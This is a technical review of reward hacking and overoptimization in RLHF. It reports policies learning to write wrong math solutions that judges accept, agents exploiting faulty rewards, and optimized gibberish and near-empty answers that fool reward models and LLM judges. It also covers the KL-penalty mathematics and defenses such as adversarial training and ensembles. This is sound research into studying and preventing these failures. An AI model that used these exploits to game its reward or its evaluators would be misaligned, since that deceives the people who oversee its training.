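In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school math problems, which have known answers. The judges saw a problem and a solution but not the correct answer, and the policies learned to write wrong solutions that the judges accepted. In one of these solutions, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

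Policy size had a mixed effect. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy took slightly longer to start fooling the judge and ended up fooling it less. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the larger policy reached a high level of fooling sooner but a lower level no sooner, and both policies ended at about the same level. The differences between judges were much larger. By the last third of training, the small policy had got the weakest judge to accept nearly all of its wrong answers and the strongest to accept about half.

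Neither experiment included a policy close to the strongest models of 2026, and Wang's policies differed in size by only a factor of three. The experiments are evidence against a steady increase in exploitation with policy size, but only over a modest range of sizes.

### Abrupt shifts under hand-written rewards

The clearest cases of larger agents exploiting a reward more come from rewards written by hand rather than learned from data. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, blood sugar control and an Atari game. For each, they also wrote a true reward to represent what the designer wanted. They trained agents whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

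In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In four of those five, the change was abrupt.

One case involved cars merging onto a highway. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the merging car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway never had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car didn't reach their destination.

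A developer who had tested only the small agents would have seen nothing wrong, and extrapolating from those results wouldn't have revealed the problem. The main reason to be careful with the reassuring results for learned reward models is that a flat trend across two or three policy sizes can't rule out a similar threshold beyond the largest one.

More capability didn't always lead to exploitation. In the Atari game, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

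Some of the cases also depend heavily on what Pan and colleagues chose to call the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It did badly only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before people could see a crisis. In the blood sugar simulation, the true reward was the cost of treatment, so the larger agent did worse because it used more insulin. It also reduced patients' risk, so many patients would prefer it.

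### When the policy is its own reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues made the measurement that Gleave had suggested, using direct preference optimization and two related methods, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven settings for how far each model could move from its reference policy. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

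These methods overoptimize too, as Gleave suspected. Loosening the settings improved the summaries up to a point, then made them worse. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Under the looser settings, the models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

But larger models were less prone to overoptimization. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy under the same settings and began to overoptimize almost at once. The largest hardly overoptimized at all with one of the three methods.

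Rafailov and colleagues also checked how well length alone predicted which summaries training had made more likely. Length predicted this much better for the smallest model than for the two larger ones, and better when the policy was kept close to its reference than when it could move further away. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on simple features. If so, a tighter constraint could make a policy rely more on length, even though it also limits the total damage.

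These methods can go wrong even with very little data. Suppose two raters disagree about which of two summaries is better, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. Training then requires only that the two stay equally likely. A policy that almost never writes either one, and nearly always writes a third summary that nobody has rated, meets this requirement just as well. Real comparisons also cover only a tiny part of all possible text and don't constrain how likely the policy is to write the rest.

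### Why the results differ

Rafailov and colleagues didn't hold the reward model fixed, because in direct preference optimization the implicit reward model grows with the policy. That may be why their larger models did better, since larger reward models were also harder to exploit in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Their result is therefore little evidence of what happens when a strong policy is trained against a weak reward model.

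The remaining experiments measure the amount of optimization differently. Gao and colleagues found that large and small policies peaked at the same KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues found that large policies peaked after fewer training steps. Both findings could be true if the larger policies in the second experiment covered more KL distance per step. In the first experiment, larger policies covered less distance per step, and the surviving KL records from the second aren't precise enough to show whether they covered more there. Even if KL divergence explained the whole difference, a developer who stops training after a fixed number of steps would need to worry about the earlier peak.

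The kind of error in the reward probably matters too. The highway reward contained one large mistake, but only a sufficiently capable agent could find a way of driving that exploited it. The errors in a learned reward model are more scattered, and many are easy to exploit. For example, a policy with half a billion parameters can learn to write a confident wrong answer to a math problem. When weak policies can already exploit most of the errors, a stronger policy has fewer new ones to find, and the severity of the exploitation depends on the quality of the judge. This would explain why judges mattered so much in the experiments of Wang and of Mahmoud and colleagues. It also suggests that policy size could matter more with better judges, which would leave only the difficult exploits. The reasoning judges that Raychev and colleagues trained may be an example, since they were the more accurate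 kind and the largest policy ran into trouble with them first, but with so few runs this is only a guess.

Size is only one kind of capability. None of these experiments tested whether a policy that understood how its reward model worked would exploit it more than an equally large policy that didn't.

### What a gold model cannot detect

Most of these experiments also treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they measure only the gap between raters' approval and the reward model's scores. Larger policies and more runs wouldn't remove this limit.

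A gold model that perfectly predicted the hurried raters' judgments would give a high score to the summary that falsely calls the bridge safe. A good proxy would too, so the result would count as a success in the experiment.

The problem is worse when policies differ in capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small policy's outputs get a proxy score of 1.5 and a gold score of 1.0, and their true value is 0.9. A larger policy's outputs get 1.8 and 1.3, but their true value is only 0.7 because some of them mislead people. The experiment would show the same gap between proxy and gold scores for both policies, and a higher gold score for the larger one. Gao and colleagues found this pattern, with a similar gap and a higher gold score for the larger policy. Nothing suggests that their larger policy was misleading anyone, but their experiment would have produced the same results if it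 had been.

A gold model also makes mistakes that people wouldn't. Gao and colleagues gave a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among ten samples, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 30,000 samples, the proxy ranked a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles highest. The gold model scored that sentence 0.55, so the experiment counted it as a better answer.

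Using several strong models as the gold standard doesn't solve this if they all apply the same flawed criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this with a policy they trained on medical questions using their better judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of questions when it compared answers using the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared them without the checklists. In a sample of the checklists, about 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include, and very little went to things it should avoid. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

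Math problems avoid part of the difficulty because they have an answer key, so Wang could count wrong solutions no matter how convincing they looked. But no people judged those solutions, so the experiment can't show whether the ones that fooled the judge would also have fooled a person. To measure exploitation of human misjudgment, researchers need an independent record of which outputs are right and people who judge the outputs without seeing that record.

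## How far does a KL penalty keep adversarial outputs out of reach?

A KL penalty lowers a policy's reward for outputs that the reference policy would almost never produce. A strong enough penalty therefore prevents long stretches of gibberish. It does less to prevent convincing wrong answers, because most of them aren't that unlikely under the reference policy, and it will do even less if better reference policies write them more often. Some developers have also weakened or dropped the penalty, especially when training models on mathematics.

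### The best policy under a penalty

For any one prompt, the penalized objective has an exact solution. The policy has to maximize

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

while its probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard way to handle such a constraint. At the maximum, every output y must satisfy

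r(y) − β · ( ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

In words: multiply each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result by rewriting the objective as β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, so the best policy is π*, and any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π*.

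Z cancels out when we compare two outputs, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes β as setting how much extra reward is needed to move the policy away from the reference policy. If the reference policy assigns an output probability e⁻⁵⁰, that output must earn about 50β more reward than the alternatives before the trained policy favors it.

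### Improbable outputs and false ones

Take β = 0.1. Each extra point of reward then multiplies an output's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Suppose a piece of gibberish scores 26.3 points above everything else the policy might write, a gap researchers have obtained by attacking a real reward model. Taken literally, this gap implies that only one rater in 260 billion would prefer an ordinary output. The penalized policy will write the gibberish more often than all other outputs combined if the reference policy gives the gibberish a probability above e⁻²⁶³, or about one in 10¹¹⁴.

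Long gibberish fails even this seemingly very weak requirement. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens and found one to which a language model gave a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, or about 10 nats per token. At this rate, an edge of 26.3 points offsets the penalty on about 26 tokens, so the penalty would keep out a page of gibberish but not a line of it. A policy could also add a few garbled tokens to the end of a fluent answer and incur extra penalty only for those tokens.

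Now suppose the policy can give a convincing wrong answer that the reference policy would give once in 1,000 tries. The wrong answer needs a reward advantage of only 0.1 · ln 1000, or 0.69 points, to become the favored output. With that advantage, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the wrong answer about two times in three. If raters do prefer it that often, neither the reward nor the penalty steers the policy away from it.

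The penalty depends only on how improbable an output was, so it also holds back good outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. A correct proof with a reference probability of e⁻³⁰ needs a reward advantage of 3 points, the same as an equally improbable piece of nonsense. A developer who wants the policy to learn something new has to let it move away from the reference policy, which also lets it move toward bad outputs.

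These calculations describe the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. In practice, the policy learns only from outputs it has sampled. A billion samples from the reference policy would almost certainly not include a given output with a probability of e⁻²⁶³, whatever the penalty. But the policy can reach such an output gradually, for example if repeating a word raises the score a little and repeating it again raises the score a little more. The penalty applies to each of these steps, so much of its effect may come from slowing the policy down. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that the penalty acted much like early stopping.

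### When the reference policy is more persuasive

By this calculation, the same KL penalty can give less protection against convincing wrong answers as models grow more capable. Suppose that two reference policies are trained with the same reward model and penalty, with β still at 0.1, and that a wrong answer scores one point above all the alternatives. If the weaker reference policy would write that answer convincingly once in a million tries, the penalized policy will give it about 2% of the time. If the stronger one would write it once in 1,000 tries, the penalized policy will give it 96% of the time.

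A stronger reference policy should also write correct answers more often, and these could outscore the wrong one. The danger is greatest on questions where the policy rarely finds the right answer and the honest alternative is to admit uncertainty. If raters mark down "I don't know", a confident wrong answer scores higher than most of what the policy could honestly say. This argument depends on the formula and on an assumption about what better models tend to write. Testing it requires measuring how often untrained reference policies produce errors that raters accept, and whether that rate rises with capability.

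Something similar happens with shortcuts unrelated to persuasion. *ARMOR* (2026) tested KL penalties in the phase of training where overoptimization sets in, using the best policy so far as the reference. The penalty didn't keep training both stable and improving. The paper's explanation is that the KL divergence averages over what the trained policy writes, so it penalizes the policy for writing things the reference wouldn't, but only slightly for dropping most of the things the reference would write. If a policy produces only one shortcut, and that shortcut has a 10% probability under the reference, the divergence is only 2.3 nats. Raising β to 1.0 held back every kind of change, not just the shortcuts.

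### What an average can hide

The KL divergence is an average over outputs, so an output that was almost impossible can become fairly common at a low total cost. Suppose that an event has a reference probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained policy makes it happen 1% of the time. The divergence is

0.01 · ln( 0.01 / e⁻²⁰⁰ ) + 0.99 · ln( 0.99 / (1 − e⁻²⁰⁰) ) ≈ 1.95 − 0.01 ≈ 1.9 nats

Best-of-n sampling with only about 18 samples per prompt has the same KL divergence. A developer monitoring this number could not tell whether the policy had become slightly more selective or had started giving a nearly unprecedented answer one time in a hundred.

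At β = 0.1, the penalty for the 1.9 nats is 0.19 points of reward, so the change is a net gain if the event scores more than about 19 points above the alternatives. Near that level, behavior can shift abruptly. When the event's advantage rises from 19 to 21 points, the best policy goes from producing it about once in 22,000 outputs to producing it in all but about one in 22,000.

Kwa and colleagues proved a theorem about this weakness of averages. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The theorem covers the total error in the score, S − W, which includes the raters' mistakes as well as the reward model's.

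The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that this chance multiplied by e^(ax) grows without limit for every positive a. Financial returns and personal wealth have heavy-tailed distributions. Distributions without this property, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed.

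The KL divergence needed to raise a policy's average score depends on the tail of the reference policy's score distribution. Suppose a policy raises its average by 10 points by producing outputs that score above a threshold t with probability 10/t. The table gives the KL divergence in nats for a heavy tail, where the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and for a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ.

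| Threshold t | How often the trained policy exceeds it | Cost with the heavy tail | Cost with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the score distribution has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no KL penalty by targeting rarer and more extreme scores. This doesn't lower the penalty if the tail is light.

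Kwa and colleagues proved this in general. If scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, for any average score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches that score within that divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, it can hardly change when the divergence is small. So a policy's average score can be arbitrarily high while its outputs are, on average, hardly better than the reference policy's. This part of the result holds even if error and quality are related.

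The light-tailed case is much more reassuring, but it needs more assumptions. If error and quality are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier example of an agent choosing among graded plans, the best policy under the penalty raises average quality by 1/β. Kwa and colleagues give a more general version of this result for light tails. They also found the same contrast between light and heavy tails for a method that discards every output below a score threshold, so the problem isn't limited to KL divergence.

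The proof that bad policies exist doesn't show that training will find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post presenting the result, warned that such a policy would be hard to recognize from its behavior because it would nearly always act like the reference policy. A reader objected that training has to sample the extreme outputs before it can reinforce them, and that developers could easily spot their enormous scores. The reply accepted this as fair criticism. The remaining worry was that future policies could work out what the reward function favors and exploit it without having done so in training.

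### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores of two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed in most cases. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings had a heavy tail, but its scores for the Llama texts showed no sign of one, and a real policy would start from something much more like those texts.

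Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so a separate search changed tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. It produced the 133-token string, which has a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ and scored only about 2.6 points above the average text. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would increase its KL divergence by 13.35 nats to gain 0.026 points. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be about fifty times the gain.

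This is decent evidence that a KL penalty could prevent gibberish for these two models. But a stronger search might find higher scores, and the other attack's 26.3-point advantage is ten times as large as the one found here. The conclusion also depends on β. Below about 0.002, the penalty alone would no longer make Starling's gibberish a worse choice than an average text, although fluent texts with above-average scores would still incur a much smaller penalty.

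Reward models with light-tailed scores probably have light-tailed errors too. If those errors were independent of quality, they shouldn't cause the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors do depend on quality, and that features which fool a reward model tend to make an output worse. In one of their examples, the reward model judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. Selecting for extreme scores then picks out mediocre outputs with large errors, so quality stops improving even though no tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

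Heavy-tailed rewards seem more likely when they come from the world rather than from a reward model. An agent that trades stocks earns heavy-tailed rewards, and agents in physics simulations have found bugs worth thousands of times the normal score. A person or model that rates on an open-ended scale might also be persuaded to give an absurdly high score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests putting upper and lower limits on the reward, or limiting how many times likelier any output can become. Both work well against very improbable outputs. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the penalty weight β is 0.1, no output can become more than e¹⁰ times likelier, so gibberish with a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ remains practically impossible. But a convincing wrong answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can become common if its reward is only 0.69 higher than that of other outputs, which the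 limits allow. If instead no output may become more than 100 times likelier, the gibberish remains practically impossible, but the wrong answer can rise to 10% of outputs. Limiting the reward also has a drawback where extreme outcomes matter, since a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### How much movement the data can support

A developer who knows how much preference data went into a reward model can estimate how far it is worth letting the policy move. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the improvement in average gold reward:

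improvement ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here K is the KL budget (the largest divergence the developer allows), M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. The last quantity, p, is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, which measures how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

The limit combines two arguments. First, if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the reference can improve the average by more than σ√(2K), even with perfect information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the others. The policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM responses, and the maximum of n normal variables grows only as √(log n).

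With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1000, the data support an improvement of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and a KL budget of 6.4 nats is enough to reach that limit. A larger budget gives the policy more room to exploit errors without raising the limit. More data would raise it, but doubling it would require increasing the number of relevant responses from 600 to about 130 billion.

Aouad and colleagues also constructed comparisons and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit, so they describe performance as growing like √min(log M, K). They then tested the dependence on data with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0%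 for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models.

Their experiments selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt and didn't train a policy. Most outputs much rarer than one in 8,192 never appeared, so the tests provide little evidence about gibberish. The theory also assumes that someone chose all the comparisons in advance. Fresh labels like those Greenblatt relies on could get around this limit.

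### Current practice

Published reports from 2025 and 2026 describe strong KL penalties, weak ones and none. Because the reports vary so much and so few come from large developers, they don't show how common each choice is.

Most of them use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy answers the same prompt several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The original version includes a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese open-weight model, states that the best penalty strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers of another such model removed the penalty from its training on reasoning tasks to speed up improvement.

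Smaller projects have also dropped the penalty. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) cites only recent practice as its reason. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for advanced science and math questions, dropped it because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of the two processors used.

Removing the penalty makes more sense in mathematics than in ordinary RLHF, since a program can often check the final answer and there may be no learned reward model to exploit. But some of the right-or-wrong verdicts in GLM-5's reasoning stage, which covered mathematics, science, code and tool use, came from judge models. *GLM-5* acknowledges that reward models which directly score an output are more prone to reward hacking. The later stage, which trains general behavior, combines them with fixed rules and with models that write out their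 evaluations.

GLM-5's training ended with a stage that pulled the policy toward earlier versions of itself to recover skills it had lost. This is somewhat like a KL penalty, but some of those versions had already been through reinforcement learning. If they had learned an exploit, this stage could preserve it.

Other developers still use the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for designing catalysts, keeps it to prevent degraded language and "exploitative outputs", but averages it per token. A hundred garbled tokens at 10 nats each then count as 10 nats instead of 1,000. Averaging therefore removes most of the extra penalty that would otherwise keep out long stretches of gibberish.

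According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a run with too weak a penalty can look like a success because the reward rises steadily, even as the KL divergence keeps climbing and performance on separate test questions falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends a β of at least 0.001. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a penalty on the whole output, a β of 0.001 multiplies the odds of a successful output by up to e¹⁰⁰⁰. That is enough to offset the improbability of a hundred tokens of gibberish, at 10 nats per token, if the gibberish passed the check. A penalty this weak may still steady the training, but it can't be what prevents such outputs.

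The guide also advises against routinely resetting the reference policy to the current one. According to the formula for the best policy, if training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.01, although the KL divergence from the latest reference may look small throughout.

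### Staying close without a penalty

A policy trained without a KL penalty may still stay fairly near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions and tool use, rewarding success and applying no KL penalty. They also trained the same model to imitate example answers from another source. At equal performance on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved less and kept more of its other abilities.

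The reason appears to be that reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own outputs, so it mostly shifts probability among things the policy already does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing four training methods on the science questions. The two that learned from the policy's own answers shifted the policy less than the two that learned from other answers, whether or not they also used wrong answers.

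They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that when the reward is always 0 or 1, this kind of training ends at the policy closest to the reference policy that always earns the reward. That helps against gibberish, but not against convincing wrong answers. Suppose that on some hard question the reference policy answers correctly 2% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the judge accepts 5% of the time, and otherwise gives an answer that the judge rejects. The closest policy that always passes drops the rejected answers and keeps the rest in proportion. It is wrong 71% of the time, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 2.7 nats.

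The outcome could be worse without a penalty. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without one collapses onto whichever successful strategies were most likely at the start. In this example, it would always give the wrong answer. Even a tiny penalty would preserve the original ratio between two outputs with equal rewards, and so keep the correct answer at 29%. On an easier question, where the correct answer starts out more likely than the misleading one, the collapse would remove the error instead.

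Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy less than imitation does, but they did not establish a limit on how far it can move. They also left open whether the pattern holds for the largest models. The result may not carry over to ordinary RLHF, because a policy has nothing more to gain by moving once it passes every check, whereas a reward model can always assign a higher score.

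Training without any penalty can also fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with GRPO got worse over time without the KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. That term measured the distance from the policy that had just generated the training data, so it limited how far the policy moved on each batch but not its total drift.

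## Do better reward models remove adversarial outputs?

A reward model can rank first on a public benchmark and still score gibberish above a good answer. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the reward model's score, using only the score itself. Before scoring, a fixed rule replaced the language model's tokens with other tokens, so the reward model received nonsense.

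The researchers tried two such rules on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The resulting gibberish scored an average of 33.64 under one rule and 43.78 under the other, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Under the second rule, all 800 responses outscored GPT-5. One response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" among scraps of several languages.

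The high scores came from particular patterns that the search found, not from nonsense in general. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat GPT-5, and the second rule's output averaged −18.15 before training began. A second Skywork reward model, built on a different language model, had the same weakness by a smaller margin.

This shows that strong reward models have such errors, but not that RLHF would find them. Zhang and colleagues left out the usual KL penalty, and the swapping rule led the search to strings that an ordinary policy would almost never write. A KL penalty of strength 0.1 would allow only about a line of such gibberish, and these responses were up to 2,048 tokens long.

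The length seems to have been necessary, at least for the first rule. When the researchers cut those responses to 1,792 tokens or fewer, their average score was lower than that of GPT-5's answers. The average jumped from about 7 to more than 30 over the last 256 tokens. A policy that wrote only a few hundred tokens of this gibberish would therefore have gained nothing, although a search for short strings might have found better ones.

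### Empty answers in ordinary training

Policies can reach empty outputs more easily than garbled ones. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding empty outputs when a training run collapsed. They were training a policy to answer questions with known answers. A language model with 72 billion parameters judged whether each response was right, given the question, the correct answer and the response.

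During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had learned to write only an opening, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge consistently marked these responses as correct.

These nearly empty answers are unnatural adversarial outputs, since anyone who knows the correct answer would reject them at a glance. But unlike gibberish, they consist of ordinary text and are improbable only because they end so soon. A KL penalty on the whole output has very few tokens to act on, so a penalty that rules out a page of gibberish may still allow an empty answer.

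Zhao and colleagues then gave ten near-empty responses, such as a single space or a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. On one set of math problems, Claude accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A test on normal answers wouldn't have revealed the problem, because on those the 72-billion-parameter judge agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did.

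Asking judges to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the large judge's average error rate to 50.9%, but raised that of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked much better on math, cutting the large judge's error rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. A judge that can see the question may be solving it and then giving the policy credit for the solution, though this is only a guess.

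### Training on the attacks

Developers can train a reward model on the errors that an attack finds in it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) automates both the attack and the training.

The researchers trained an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scored above a typical answer but that a second reward model scored very low. Two reward models are unlikely to make the same odd error, so a large disagreement suggests, without human review, that the response is bad. The researchers kept the responses with unusually large disagreements and paired each with a decent ordinary answer labeled as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they repeated the process on the new model.

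The attack fooled three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively, according to people who compared the responses. The smallest model overrated responses that merely repeated the prompt, the next overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest overrated text without punctuation. These outputs did not come from a rule that swapped tokens, so a language model can learn to write them itself if its reward favors errors. Ordinary training had success rates of only 18% to 24%, even when it continued for three times as long as was useful.

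An automatic judge would have missed many of these errors. A 405-billion-parameter language model rated only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model as successful, compared with 83% for people.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the repair on smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. In a separate experiment with a gold model, the repair raised the best score only slightly, and its main benefit was a smaller decline afterward. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

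*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained with adversarially trained reward models moved less from the reference policy per token, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase the judge's preference further.

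These results favor Greenblatt's view that a reward model generalizes from corrections. If each correction had fixed only one exact response, a thousand examples could hardly have stopped the attack. However, the researchers tested the repaired models only with the kind of attack that had produced the examples. Go programs trained against known attacks remained vulnerable, and a different kind of attack might succeed here too. Adding more than about 1,000 examples also made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training on the gibberish from their own study to future work.

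Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge in a similar way. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined data accepted the ten near-empty responses only 0.1% of the time, although none of the ten appeared in the added examples. It agreed with people about as well as before.

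But most of that improvement came from the ordinary examples. The same model accepted 12.6% of the near-empty responses before this training and 1.1% after training on the ordinary examples alone, even though the labels for those examples came from the 72-billion-parameter model that the policy had fooled. The added fragments mattered more in the worst case, where they cut the error rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Training a judge for its particular job may therefore remove many crude exploits before anyone looks for them.

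### Several reward models instead of one

Adversarial training can only repair errors found through attacks. An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, may also protect against undiscovered errors. Suppose one of five reward models gives some gibberish 40 points and the other four give it −5. An ensemble that uses the average score would give it 4, and one that uses the lowest would give it −5, so in either case the policy has much less to gain from the first model's error.

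Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) report the most favorable results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with five reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, they saw no overoptimization when they used the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a KL penalty, but 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, they needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance.

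Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels, and repeated both the pretraining on general text and the later training on preferences. Their reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons but disagreed elsewhere. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time.

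That disagreement makes an ensemble useful. In a summarization test with best-of-n sampling, summaries picked by the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose models shared the same pretraining and 90% for one whose models were pretrained separately.

But all members of the more varied ensemble shared some errors, and the policies exploited them. On a task that rewarded helpful answers, the share of answers written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%, although people had not favored lists in that data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy, presumably because a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong.

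Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline cases but can make the same errors far from their training data. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and output quality, and found −0.05 for ordinary outputs and −0.70 for the attacker's outputs. Disagreement is therefore a good way to detect outputs that fool one reward model, but a poor measure of the quality of ordinary text.

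Ensembles probably work best against gibberish, because strings that one reward model overrates often score poorly on another. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks did not transfer between the Nemotron reward models with 70 and 340 billion parameters. Ensembles help less with fluent text that every member overrates because they were all trained on the same comparisons. And if the raters themselves prefer a false summary, reward models that accurately predict their preferences will all score it higher.

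### Larger reward models

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the coefficient b in the formula for reinforcement learning fell steadily as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed. Gold scores therefore climbed at about the same rate at first but kept rising for longer. More preference data also helped, although reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. (Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as finding that larger reward models and more data make overoptimization worse, which is the reverse of its result.)

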